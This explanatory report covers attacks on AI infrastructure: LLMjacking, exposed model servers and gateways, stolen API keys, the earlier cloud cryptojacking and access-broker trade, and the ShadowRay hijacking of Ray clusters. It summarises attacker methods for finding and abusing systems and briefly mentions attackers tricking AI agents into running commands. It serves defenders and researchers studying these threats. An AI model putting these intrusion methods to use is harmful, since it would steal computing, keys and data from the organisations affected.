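# Attacks on AI computing and model infrastructure, and the trade in attack tools and stolen access

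## What attackers want from AI systems and how they find it

Attacks on AI infrastructure are break-ins to the computers, software, accounts and files used to train and run AI models. The attackers, whom security firms call threat actors, include ordinary criminals and groups that work for governments, and many sell what they steal. Some want free computing power. Others want to use a paid model at someone else's expense, copy a model, or reach the rest of a company's network through a poorly guarded AI system.

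The best-known of these crimes is LLMjacking, which means using someone else's account or server to run AI models at their expense. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The cloud security firm Sysdig, whose researchers coined the word in May 2024, calls it "the new cryptomining", a reference to cryptojacking, an older crime in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, made the same comparison to journalists in Warsaw, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). If the comparison holds, attacks on AI infrastructure are developing as attacks on cloud computing did, from scattered break-ins into a trade with suppliers, tools and prices, and defenders have some idea of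 what to expect.

### The parts of an AI system

AI models are trained on clusters of machines fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. GPUs cost so much to buy or rent that a cluster is worth hijacking for its computing power alone. An intruder can also assemble a cluster in a victim's cloud account. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated. The attacker found an access token that a developer had left exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud environment. The attacker then applied for a larger allowance of Nvidia GPUs and ran several large machines on the victim's bill. The attacker also set up an AI system there that searched the victim's data and answered questions from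 it, so the company lost information as well as money.

Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights file can run the model on their own hardware, where the owner can't see how it is used. The owner can remove an intruder from a server or cancel a stolen password, but can't take back a copied file.

To use a model, someone loads its weights onto a model server, a machine that runs the model and answers requests. Much of the software for this is free. Ollama, one of the most popular programs, lets a person run a model on a laptop or a rented machine within minutes. It is also one of many AI tools that ship with no login, according to *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* by the cloud security firm Wiz. An owner who connects such a server to the internet without adding a password creates an exposed endpoint, a service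 that anyone can reach and use. A thief who finds one gets free answers, and sometimes uses them to attack other people. Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents, reports in *Proof Over Prediction* that intruders used hijacked endpoints to run autonomous hacking agents against other organisations without the endpoint owners' knowledge.

Companies that buy access to models from several providers often use an AI gateway, software that routes each request to the right provider and holds the keys for all of them. One break-in to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, can yield keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Wiz, the gateway may also have permissions in the company's cloud and connections to its internal databases and tools. It is probably the best single target in the system for a thief, since it offers access to paid models,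 data and a way into the wider network.

Some of the attackers who broke into Wiz's decoy gateways went straight for the master key, which LiteLLM kept in memory rather than in a file on disk. Ordinary password-stealing tools would have missed it, so the intruders, or whoever built their tools, had studied the software. They also checked which company's model the gateway connected to. Wiz interprets this as a way to decide whether to take the key, use up the victim's allowance or move on.

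Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI models through the same cloud accounts that customers use for storage and computing, so a business that opened an account to host its website may also be able to run some of the best models in the world, even if it has never used them. In several incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2026, intruders turned on AI services that had been off, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. A cloud AI account also gives an intruder a route to everything else the company keeps in its cloud. One intruder searched a victim's data warehouse for database logins and administrator passwords.

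The outermost target is the API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service at the key owner's expense. A thief with a key can use the service from anywhere without breaking in. The key's value depends largely on how much its owner can spend. Collier says that criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but will pay for a company's. A stolen key also helps hide the thief's identity. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes criminals who used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective.

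### Three ways of finding targets

One way attackers find AI systems is by scanning the internet. They send a short request to many addresses and note which ones reply as a model server would. Commercial search engines for internet-connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, scan continuously, and defenders use them too. In September 2025, researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, used Shodan to count 1,139 exposed Ollama servers. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger insecurestack, reports that the same search found more than 25,000 in April 2026. Part of the rise is due to Shodan becoming better at recognising Ollama in the meantime. The blogger doubts, probably rightly, that this explains the full 22-fold rise, but the two counts alone are not enough to work out how fast exposure grew.

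Attackers scan for badly configured gateways as well as open servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them from two campaigns. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports that in one campaign, attackers tried to trick the servers into contacting machines the attackers controlled. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) explains that in the other, they probed for more than 70 models, hoping to find misconfigured intermediary servers that would leak access to paid services. Attackers also act quickly when a new flaw appears. Zenity saw them exploit a critical weakness in LiteLLM within five days of its publication, and Wiz warns that some start even sooner, working out the flaw from the fix as soon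 as it appears in the public code.

Attackers can collect leaked or stolen keys without scanning servers. Programmers leave keys in code they publish and apps they release, and attackers gather them in bulk. One French-speaking operator in Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps, took them apart and searched them for secrets. Another group harvested keys from public GitHub pages and tested each with a request too small to set off the victim's alarms, Help Net Security reports. Attackers also use credential stealers, malware that collects passwords, keys and tokens from infected computers. Newer versions of two of them, LUMMAC.V2 and ACRSTEALER, look for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain unencrypted keys. Google found one attacker's server that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services,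 according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

This second method probably does more financial damage than scanning, although scanning produces more striking counts. Mandiant's responders found that LLMjackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. The pattern extends beyond AI. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 83% of compromises to stolen or abused identities.

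The last route is through shared software. AI developers build their systems largely from packages, ready-made components maintained by others, and often install new versions with little checking. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with one of these packages and reaches everyone who installs it, without having to find the victims first. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that in March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects, including LiteLLM, and planted a credential stealer in the code. In February 2026, researchers reported malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that users give wide control of their computers.

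Google's analysts conclude that the leading models remain hard to break and that attackers target the software around them. Google sells one of those models, so it has an interest in saying they are hard to break. Evidence from Wiz's decoys supports the claim that attackers target the surrounding software.

### Miners, resellers, extortionists, spies and insiders

Cryptocurrency miners care least about AI. Several of the break-ins that Wiz recorded ended with the intruder installing a program to mine Monero. Ordinary processors can mine this cryptocurrency, so an AI server is useful to a miner even if it has no GPU. A miner needs a machine that nobody watches closely. One intruder hid the mining program in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An administrator would expect to see that name on a machine with AI software.

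Resellers want model access they can sell. Google describes a division of labour in which one group breaks into companies and another runs what Google calls an LLM Mixer, an underground service that pools stolen access and resells it. Other hackers are likely customers because stolen access lowers the cost of premium models and fast computing, which Google's analysts count among the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI in their own operations.

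Extortion groups take whatever the owner would pay to keep private. In the second quarter of 2026, Google saw several groups steal companies' AI models, prompts and source code and threaten to publish them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims included technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe.

Spies can use other people's AI systems as a source of research and as a place to run their own models. A Chinese state group that Google tracks as UNC6508 has targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google also suspects the group of running its own AI models inside cloud environments it had broken into. This saves money, but secrecy may matter more to a government. Running a model on a victim's server avoids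 the record that using Claude or Gemini would leave with an American company that looks for misuse.

Insiders are employees and contractors who may want money or a better position at a competitor, or may be working for a foreign government. They don't need any of the three search methods, because they already know where the valuable files are and have a valid login. Passwords and firewalls do little against someone whose job requires access, so an employer has to notice unusual copying or limit what any one person can reach.

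These groups also trade with one another. TeamPCP sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals and has worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from what it stole. A company that discovers that a key has been stolen therefore cannot tell from the theft alone whether to expect a large usage bill or a ransom demand.

### How outsiders know, and what they miss

Much of the public evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to record what attackers do to them. Honeypots are useful for studying methods but poor for measuring harm, because they record attempts rather than victims. GreyNoise's count of 91,403 sessions does not show how many real servers were compromised. A single person with an automated scanner can generate thousands of sessions, and some scanning is done by researchers. Honeypots also miss insiders and thieves who use stolen keys.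 Researchers still have to guess at some details of the methods. Wiz saw attackers trick AI agents into running commands, but it did not capture the wording of the instructions and published a reconstruction.

Internet-wide scans have a related weakness. They count doors that stand open, and cannot show whether anyone has walked in.

Incident responders see real victims and can often trace an intrusion from the first stolen password to the final bill, but they know only about their own clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), for instance, bases its figures on the targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated during 2025. Such figures omit small firms that pay an odd bill and change their password, as well as companies that never notice an attack. The second group may be large. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thinks this is the best time for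 hackers to break in unnoticed because businesses are only starting to work out how much AI they will use, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

Apart from the attackers, only AI providers can examine the requests themselves. Anthropic reconstructed the ShinyHunters cases from the criminals' use of Claude. But a provider sees only its own service, and a request made with a stolen key looks at first like the customer's normal business. Providers also can't see models that people run on their own machines. That is partly why researchers at the security firm SentinelOne and at Censys mapped exposed Ollama servers, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. Anthropic also warns that it publishes its most notable cases, which are not typical, so they don't show how common a crime is.

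Court filings can include names, private messages and payments, which technical evidence rarely reveals. They exist only when a prosecutor or a company has identified someone and thinks a case is worth bringing, so they leave out most criminals in countries that will not extradite them. A complaint or an indictment gives only one side's account until a court tests it, often years after the events.

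Most publishers of this evidence also sell defenses against the attacks they describe. Wiz, for example, ends its account of the decoys with a list of its own products. This gives firms a reason to favor alarming figures, though it doesn't make their findings false, and the technical details are often specific enough for competitors to check. There are also fewer independent sources than the amount of press coverage suggests. Much of the coverage from autumn 2026 repeats two Google Threat Intelligence Group publications, the September edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which the group wrote with Mandiant in November. Google owns Mandiant, and in 2025 it agreed to buy Wiz.

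## How attacks on cloud computing became a trade, 2017 to 2024

The comparison between LLMjacking and cryptojacking refers to the history of earlier attacks on cloud accounts. Cloud providers charge the account holder by the hour, so a thief who gets into an account can run as many machines as its limits allow at the customer's expense. The first intruders known to have done this on a large company's account, in 2017, had found systems that someone had forgotten to secure. By 2024, a newcomer could buy a tool, a list of targets and a course on how to use them, or just a working login.

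### Unlocked dashboards

RedLock, a cloud security startup, reported the early cases. In October 2017 it said that intruders were mining cryptocurrency in cloud accounts belonging to Aviva, a British insurer, and Gemalto, a Dutch digital security company. According to Verdict, RedLock discovered this after finding open administrative consoles for Kubernetes, a program that runs a company's applications across many machines. CircleID (2018), which quotes RedLock's later report, adds that the consoles contained login keys for Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts.

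A few months later, RedLock's researchers found keys to another Amazon account exposed on the internet. The account was Tesla's, and intruders were already mining cryptocurrency in it, according to Hackett (2018), in *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency*. They had again got in through a Kubernetes console with no password. To stay hidden, they seem to have deliberately kept the mining program's processor use low, and they masked their internet addresses behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many legitimate websites.

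The same keys also gave access to telemetry, mapping and servicing data from Tesla vehicles. Tesla told Hackett that the impact seemed limited to engineering test cars and that it had found no sign of harm to customers' privacy. RedLock did not know how long the miners had been inside or how much they had earned, and there is no figure for Tesla's loss.

RedLock, which sold protection against cryptojacking, estimated that 8% of organisations using public clouds had suffered it. According to FindLaw's *Hackers Cryptojack Tesla Cloud*, the company expected in early 2018 that cryptojacking would become serious on all three big clouds, mainly through stolen account credentials, and that forecast has held up well.

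### TeamTNT's worms

TeamTNT, a threat actor active since late 2019, automated the search for open systems by writing worms, malware that spreads from machine to machine without an operator's help. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, a study for Sysdig (Lang, 2022), traces how the operation grew. The first worm attacked servers running Redis, a database program, and installed a Monero miner on each. TeamTNT then turned to Docker, which runs applications in self-contained packages called containers. If a Docker installation accepts instructions from anyone on the internet, an intruder can start a container with a miner inside without exploiting a software flaw. A later campaign, Chimaera, also targeted Kubernetes and Amazon systems. TeamTNT allegedly took over more than 10,000 machines in that campaign and ran them from a custom dashboard.

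TeamTNT may have been one man, as Lang found very little evidence of a second member. The self-declared leader, who goes by Hildegard and is probably German, joked about security companies on Twitter. When a Chilean researcher posted screenshots of TeamTNT's control panel, Hildegard offered him a login to the server to save him time. Because TeamTNT was so open and quieter groups left less to study, it is the best-documented attacker of the period, but it is probably not typical.

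In August 2020 researchers found a TeamTNT worm that stole Amazon cloud credentials. Cado Security's *Team TNT* describes it as the first worm the firm had seen with code for doing this. Amazon's command-line software keeps a user's keys in an unencrypted file, and the worm sent a copy of that file to TeamTNT's server. The infected machine's processor limits what a cryptocurrency miner can earn, but stolen keys may let a thief start bigger machines or read the company's stored data.

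At first TeamTNT did little with the keys, as far as Cado could tell. Cado's researchers sent it decoy keys that would raise an alarm if anyone tried them, but no one had done so by the time they published. They concluded that TeamTNT either checked stolen keys by hand or had automation that did not work. By 2022, Lang reports, TeamTNT's scripts were also contacting the Amazon service that issues credentials to each rented machine. Sysdig believed that TeamTNT wanted these credentials to start more machines for mining.

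Cado noticed that the worm contained code from Kinsing, another mining worm, and predicted that other worms would copy the credential theft. At least one later campaign looked much like TeamTNT's. Datadog's *Analysis of TeamTNT doppelganger* describes an attacker, still active in January 2024, who tried to keep access by using stolen cloud credentials to create new user accounts.

### What the miner earned and the victim paid

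The 119 infected systems that Cado could see had helped TeamTNT earn only about three Monero coins, worth roughly $300, though this was just one of the group's campaigns.

Sysdig made the best-known estimate of what this mining cost victims in 2022. Lang's team recovered ten TeamTNT wallets from malware samples and traced about 40 coins to them, worth some $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. The team then ran mining software on many configurations of rented Amazon machines and found that mining one coin cost a median of about $11,000 in rental charges. Lang estimated from these figures that the victims' bill was $430,000, or $53 for every dollar TeamTNT made.

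Sysdig calculated the $430,000 by assuming that every coin was mined on a machine rented at Amazon's prices, not by adding up real bills. Some victims may have owned their servers and lost only electricity and speed. The ratio of victims' costs to attackers' earnings also depends on the price of Monero. At the 2020 price of about $100 a coin, half the price Sysdig used, the same rental cost would have been $110 for every dollar earned. The total could still be too low, since TeamTNT probably had wallets that nobody found.

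Even if the ratio is off by a factor of two or three, mining wastes nearly all the value of what the miner steals. That gave criminals a reason to look for ways to put stolen cloud accounts to better use, or to look for buyers who could.

### Kits for stealing and abusing cloud accounts

Spam was one such use. Companies send receipts, reminders and login codes through cloud email and text-message services, and a criminal with a company's keys can send messages at its expense. *AndroxGh0st*, a December 2022 report by the cloud security firm Lacework, attributes nearly a third of the stolen-key incidents the firm had seen over the preceding year to spam or malicious email, and links most of those to the AndroxGh0st program.

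Androxgh0st searches for websites built with Laravel, a framework for the programming language PHP. A Laravel site has a settings file that often contains keys for Amazon, email and texting services. If the site's owner has left the file readable from the web, Androxgh0st copies the keys. It can then use the Amazon key to check how much email the account may send, or to create a new administrator account for the thief. Fortinet, which later bought Lacework, counts more than 200 customer alerts since 2022 for Androxgh0st or similar programs.

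The spammers and the miners seem to have been mostly different people. Lacework found that 68% of email-abuse activity on Amazon's cloud came from Windows computers, compared with 20% of suspected cryptojacking activity. But some attackers did both. The US government advisory *Known Indicators of Compromise Associated with Androxgh0st Malware* (FBI and CISA, 2024) lists a mining program among the files that attackers downloaded to hacked websites. It also warns that attackers were using Androxgh0st to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, to search for more victims.

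AlienFox was a larger kit made up of many scripts. Some gathered targets, others took keys from badly configured web servers, and later versions tested the keys and automated the spam. In *Dissecting AlienFox*, a SentinelOne report, Delamotte (2023) found scripts that looked for the keys of 18 services. Many of those services only send messages and have no computing power to mine with, so the kit exposed businesses that a miner would have ignored. One script collected targets from LeakIX, a site where security researchers report misconfigured websites. LeakIX gives owners 30 days to fix a fault before it publishes the details, so criminals could pick out the owners who had done nothing.

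Legion had much the same functions as Androxgh0st and appears to be related to it. Its sellers used the messaging app Telegram, and a YouTube channel offered tutorial videos. Darktrace's *Legion* (2023) reports the findings of researchers at Cado, a firm Darktrace later acquired. The researchers took the videos as a sign that Legion was probably a paid product with many users. Two Telegram groups they watched had a combined 5,000 members, though not every member will have bought a licence. Cado Security's *Updates to Legion* later described a version with more functions for attacking cloud systems.

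Neither Darktrace nor Delamotte gives a price for these kits. Sellers would have struggled to keep prices up anyway, because the kits were mostly readable scripts that any customer could pass on. AlienFox's developers put their names, and sometimes purchase details, at the top of their scripts. One version included a request not to spread the tools, but copies still circulated on Telegram, and anyone could download some parts from GitHub. The owner of one Legion group warned members that the user named in the researchers' copy was a scammer, so that copy was probably pirated too.

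Resellers often changed little more than the name. The FBI and CISA list 19 labels that attackers had used in place of "androxgh0st" in the program's web requests. SentinelOne's *Xeon Sender*, a study of a tool for sending spam texts, compared versions from 2022 onwards and found no significant differences apart from the credited author and sometimes the tool's name. Multigrabber, another program for collecting keys, stayed on sale after its original developers appeared to stop work, because other groups had the code. A count of named tools therefore overstates how many people were writing them. Some work was independent, however. *Exploring FBot* (Delamotte, 2024) describes a kit that resembles Legion but contains none of the widely shared Androxgh0st code.

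### Access brokers

An access broker breaks into organisations, or collects logins to them, and sells that access to other criminals. Buyers don't have to break in themselves, and the broker can sell to spammers, cryptocurrency miners and extortionists without learning their methods. Criminals were selling stolen accounts before most of the kits became known. Lacework examined web-hosting accounts listed for sale around the end of 2021 and found that half were with two companies, HostGator and Bluehost.

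The most detailed look at such a business came from an attacker's mistake. In 2024 someone broke into a Sysdig honeypot and used it to request a list of the contents of a public online storage folder unrelated to Sysdig. *EMERALDWHALE* (Hernández, 2024) reports that the folder held over a terabyte of tools, logs and stolen data, including more than 15,000 cloud credentials. Sysdig named the operation EMERALDWHALE.

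EmeraldWhale's operators scanned the internet for web servers that exposed the settings of Git, a program developers use to track changes to their code. Those settings can include a login to a private code repository. Developers are more likely to leave keys in private code because they think nobody else will see it, so the operators copied the repositories and searched them for more credentials. Sysdig examined about 6,000 of the stolen GitHub logins and found that roughly 2,000 were valid.

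Hernández also gives some of the few published prices from this trade. A list of 67,000 web addresses with exposed Git settings sold for $100 on Telegram, or about 0.15 cents an address. A stolen account could be worth hundreds of dollars. Most of the difference presumably pays for labour, since somebody has to visit the addresses, extract the keys and discard those that don't work. Sellers offered working keys in packs or through automated shops, which are websites and Telegram bots that complete a sale without a human seller. Some also sold courses in running spam and phishing campaigns.

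SecurityWeek's *Honeypot Surprise* reports that Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, considers EmeraldWhale effectively an access broker. Sysdig saw a market for the kind of material in the folder, but published no record of EmeraldWhale selling any. The group's operators may have wanted the credentials for their own spam. Clark also suspects that they pirated their tools. Sellers normally encrypt these programs, but the copies in the folder were readable and had comments in French.

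### Five forms of trade

Criminals exchanged tools and access in several ways, which differed in what the customer received and how much ongoing work the seller had to do.

| Form | What the customer gets | Example from the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | A copy of a tool or list to keep, for one payment | The $100 list of exposed addresses |
| Subscription | Use of a tool for as long as the payments continue, often with updates | No clear case among the kits described here |
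| Service | Use of a tool that the seller runs, through a website or bot | A version of Xeon Sender on a web server |
| Sale of access | Working keys, logins or a way into a company's systems | Packs of tested cloud keys |
| Free release | A copy at no charge | AlienFox modules on GitHub |

Real offers don't always fit one row of the table. Darktrace mentions licences for Legion without saying whether they expired, so these could have been outright sales or subscriptions. SentinelOne doesn't say whether users had to pay for the web version of Xeon Sender, but notes that it suited less skilled criminals, who might struggle to install the original.

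Someone who sells a readable script may soon find a customer giving it away. Running the tool as a service keeps the code out of customers' hands, so they have to come back to use it. Stolen access also brings repeat business, because it stops working when the owner notices and changes the key. Releasing a tool for free earns nothing directly, but it can build a following. The author credited in the latest version of Xeon Sender had a Telegram channel with more than 200 members, where he posted a range of tools and showed how they worked.

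### Defences and their effects

Automatic scanning for leaked keys has probably done the most to disrupt this supply. Companies regularly search public code for credentials, and when Amazon finds one of its own keys, it restricts what a thief can do with it. Hernández, an experienced researcher, judges that this has made collecting keys from public GitHub repositories less effective, but gives no before-and-after figures. EmeraldWhale's interest in private repositories is consistent with that judgement, since attackers would have little reason to go to that trouble if public code still supplied enough good keys.

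Scanning public code for leaked keys has to be quick to work. TechBeacon's *How Attackers Catch Vulnerabilities Before Defenders Do* says that attackers find newly published keys within minutes and appear to search new code automatically. Lacework's *Cloud Threat Report* (2022) found that attackers were using stolen identities sooner. Scanning public code also does not protect keys on infected computers or misconfigured web servers. According to Datadog, the most common cloud attack in the first quarter of 2025 was still an attempt to explore Amazon's email service with a long-lived key, which works until someone revokes it.

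Customers can undo default settings meant to keep dashboards from being exposed. Kubeflow, a set of tools for running machine learning on Kubernetes, keeps its management page off the public internet by default. Sophos' *Microsoft Azure users leave front door open for cryptomining crooks* describes how some administrators changed this setting, apparently for convenience, and gave cryptocurrency miners a way in. Miners were therefore breaking into machine-learning systems well before the term LLMjacking came into use. The default may still have protected users who kept it, since they would not appear in an incident report.

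Another safeguard made stolen accounts more attractive. US rules require companies to complete a laborious approval process before they can send texts in bulk. This keeps criminals from opening their own accounts, but SentinelOne's researchers expect it to push spammers towards hijacking the accounts of businesses that have already completed the process.

### Five stages to test

This history can be divided into five stages, which give the later AI cases something to be measured against:

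1. Opportunistic use of exposed services. Intruders find an unlocked system and use whatever it offers, as the miners at Aviva, Gemalto and Tesla did.
2. Purpose-built automation. Someone writes software to find and take over one kind of system in bulk, like TeamTNT's worms for Redis and Docker.
3. Theft of credentials. Attackers take keys that open a whole account, and no longer depend on the machine they first broke into.
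4. Division of labour and resale. Some people write tools, others collect access, and others buy it.
5. Extortion and espionage. Intruders want the victim's data or secrets more than its computers.

The stages are a way to organize the analysis, and events in the cloud did not follow their order. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber accounts before RedLock found the miners at Tesla. According to Hackett, they reportedly used Amazon keys that Uber's developers had left on GitHub, so credential theft and a large data theft came at the beginning. The Tesla break-in involved an exposed console, stolen keys and sensitive files all at once.

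The early methods stayed in use after later ones appeared. EmeraldWhale relied entirely on other people's configuration mistakes in 2024, and *7 Cloud Security Lessons from the AWS Crypto Mining Campaign* (Hammack, 2026) describes a recent mining operation in Amazon accounts that depended on legitimate access. The stages are better read as additions to what criminals can do than as a sequence every group follows. TeamTNT, which may have had only one member, covered the first three, while many users of AlienFox and Legion could start at the fourth by using somebody else's kit.

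Attackers can use a supply-chain attack at any stage of the sequence, and one poisoned package may complete the first three stages at once. In October 2021 attackers took over the account of a developer who maintained ua-parser-js, a widely used software package, and issued an update that installed a Monero miner. In 2022 Sysdig reported that attackers were hiding miners in ready-made containers offered to the public. TeamPCP later compromised LiteLLM in a similar way.

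The fifth stage has the weakest support. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, used the TeamTNT case to warn about data leaks, ransomware and destruction through open databases, but only as possibilities. Lang notes that ransomware attracts far more police attention than mining, which may have kept some criminals away from extortion. He also acknowledges that espionage was taking place in 2022 and "flew under the radar". Mining increases the victim's bill enough to be noticed eventually, but a spy with a valid key can copy files and leave the bill almost unchanged. Espionage in the cloud may seem to have started late mainly because defenders were slow to notice it.

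## The hijacking of Ray computing clusters, 2023 to 2026

Attackers got into Ray clusters much as the miners had at Tesla, through a control panel that anyone on the internet could open. Ray is free software that spreads a large computing job over many machines, and AI developers use it to train, adapt and run models. Anyscale develops Ray and also sells a hosted version. Since February 2024 at the latest, attackers have been taking over Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency, and they have found passwords, cloud keys and AI models on the machines.

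### Why anyone who reaches a cluster can use it

The largest models don't fit in one machine's memory, so developers divide the work among several machines. With Ray, a developer submits a program as a job to a cluster of machines, called nodes. Ray finds free processors and GPUs on the nodes and gives each node its share of the work. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that a job can be any program, including ordinary system commands. Anyscale lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

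Ray's dashboard is a web page that shows what a cluster is doing and lets developers submit jobs. Until late 2025 it had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could submit a job, and the cluster would run it as it would the owner's. Attackers did not need to find a programming error, because Ray is designed to run the code it is sent. Many of the hijacked clusters also ran jobs with administrator rights, so an intruder could read nearly everything on them.

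### The dispute over the missing login

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and a researcher named Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of a login, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the international catalogue of software flaws. *CVE-2023-48022*, the entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. It also records the maintainers' objection that the report is irrelevant because, according to Ray's documentation, users should run it only on a strictly controlled network.

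Anyscale argued that firewalls should keep strangers away from a cluster. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and stop isolating their clusters, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*. A login would also be complicated to build and might break existing installations, so Anyscale postponed it to an unspecified later version.

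According to Berenice Flores Garcia, the Bishop Fox consultant who wrote up the flaw, a stranger who submitted a job could take over the operating system on every node, or try to obtain the credentials that Amazon's cloud issues to the cluster.

Anyscale and Oligo Security agreed on how Ray works but disagreed about who is responsible when a user exposes it. Anyscale was right that a login can't replace a firewall, and its documentation did warn users. But Oligo found installation templates that opened the dashboard on all of the machine's network connections, and it complained that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged a similar setup. A developer who followed those instructions could break the maintainers' main safety rule without knowing it. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the flaw, which makes it hard to blame users alone.

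The dispute also left users less safe. The organisation that runs the catalogue marks such entries "disputed" without ruling on who is right, and many automated scanners skip disputed entries. Google's database of open-source flaws had no entry for this one at first. A company that relied on a scanner would probably have received no warning, and there was no fixed version to install. Oligo's researchers called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability" and named it ShadowRay.

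### The first campaign

Oligo Security made the attacks public in March 2024, after finding hundreds of compromised clusters. Most contained cryptocurrency-mining programs or reverse shells, which let an outsider run commands on the machine. The researchers thought the attackers probably belonged to an established group, given the scale of the attacks and how they unfolded.

The starting date is uncertain. The earliest miner the researchers noticed was installed on February 21, 2024. They moved the start back to September 5, 2023, because an internet address linked to that miner had been accepting connections since then. This would put the first break-in before Anyscale disclosed the flaw in November. But an open connection shows only that someone could have got in, and the researchers wrote that the breach "might have started" then. They overstate this evidence when they say elsewhere that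 some machines had been compromised for at least seven months.

The number of victims is also unclear. The report refers to thousands of compromised servers, while the researchers told TechTarget that they had seen about 500 exposed internet addresses. Both figures can be right because one address can lead to a cluster of many machines, but the smaller figure is closer to a count of organisations. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. That is weak evidence about the people most at risk, who ran the free software on their own machines.

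The clusters held logins for company databases and keys for OpenAI, the payment service Stripe and the messaging service Slack. Some machines also kept a history of past commands, which can include passwords that somebody typed. Much of Oligo Security's account of this material describes what a thief could do with it. An attacker with a key for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, could replace a company's model with a tampered copy and so reach everyone who downloaded it, but Oligo reported no case of this. It had better evidence for the theft of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a computer stores its users' passwords. Job records showed that attackers had repeatedly printed out files of these hashes.

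The firm also estimated that the machines attackers might have compromised were worth almost $1 billion, and it quoted rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for a single machine. The estimate does not measure victims' losses or the miners' earnings. The only published indication of earnings is that one attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 members in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their rewards.

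Anyscale responded within days with a tool that lets users check whether outsiders can reach their cluster. It reports whether the cluster's ports are open but does not check what is running on them, according to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, a summary of Anyscale's announcement. The tool does not add a login, although TechTarget described it as an authentication tool.

### ShadowRay 2.0

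The flaw was still there in November 2025, when Oligo's researchers found a second campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes the campaign to new attackers who used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

The attackers found targets by sending a small test job to many addresses. The job made any cluster that ran it contact a free service that security testers use to confirm that a program has run, and this revealed the cluster's address. Intruders in the first campaign had used the same method.

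The next job listed processors, GPUs and cloud keys. Some scripts skipped machines with fewer than four processors, and the attackers later raised that minimum to eight. One script labelled a machine "VERY GOOD BOY" if it had at least eight processors and gave them full control. When a job failed, the attackers could read the error message in the dashboard and correct their script. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every node. Because Ray is designed to distribute programs, they didn't have to break into each machine separately, as an intruder in an ordinary network usually does.

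The mining software took about 60% of a cluster's capacity, presumably so that the owner's work would carry on and nobody would investigate. On one cluster of more than a thousand nodes, the software ran 60% of the machines at full power. The attackers gave their programs the names of routine Linux processes and encrypted the mining traffic so that it resembled web browsing. They were especially interested in Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed these GPUs as idle while a hidden program was using almost 24 gigabytes of their memory.

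The intruders also stole a login with full administrator rights to the database behind a working application. The researchers saw cloud keys on the hijacked machines and the weights of companies' own models on some of them. One server was connected to a shared drive that held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets from several years' work.

The theft of database logins is well supported, but nobody has shown that the attackers copied any models. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could have stolen them. Wiz lists models and datasets among the things the attackers took, but its short summary of the campaign appears to restate Oligo's research and offers no evidence of its own.

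Hijacked clusters then sent test jobs to other Ray clusters around the world, much as TeamTNT's worms had searched for open Docker systems. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the growth as exponential but give no count of infections over time. They say the attacker waited for a new cluster to report back before sending the full set of programs, so the worm may have needed some supervision.

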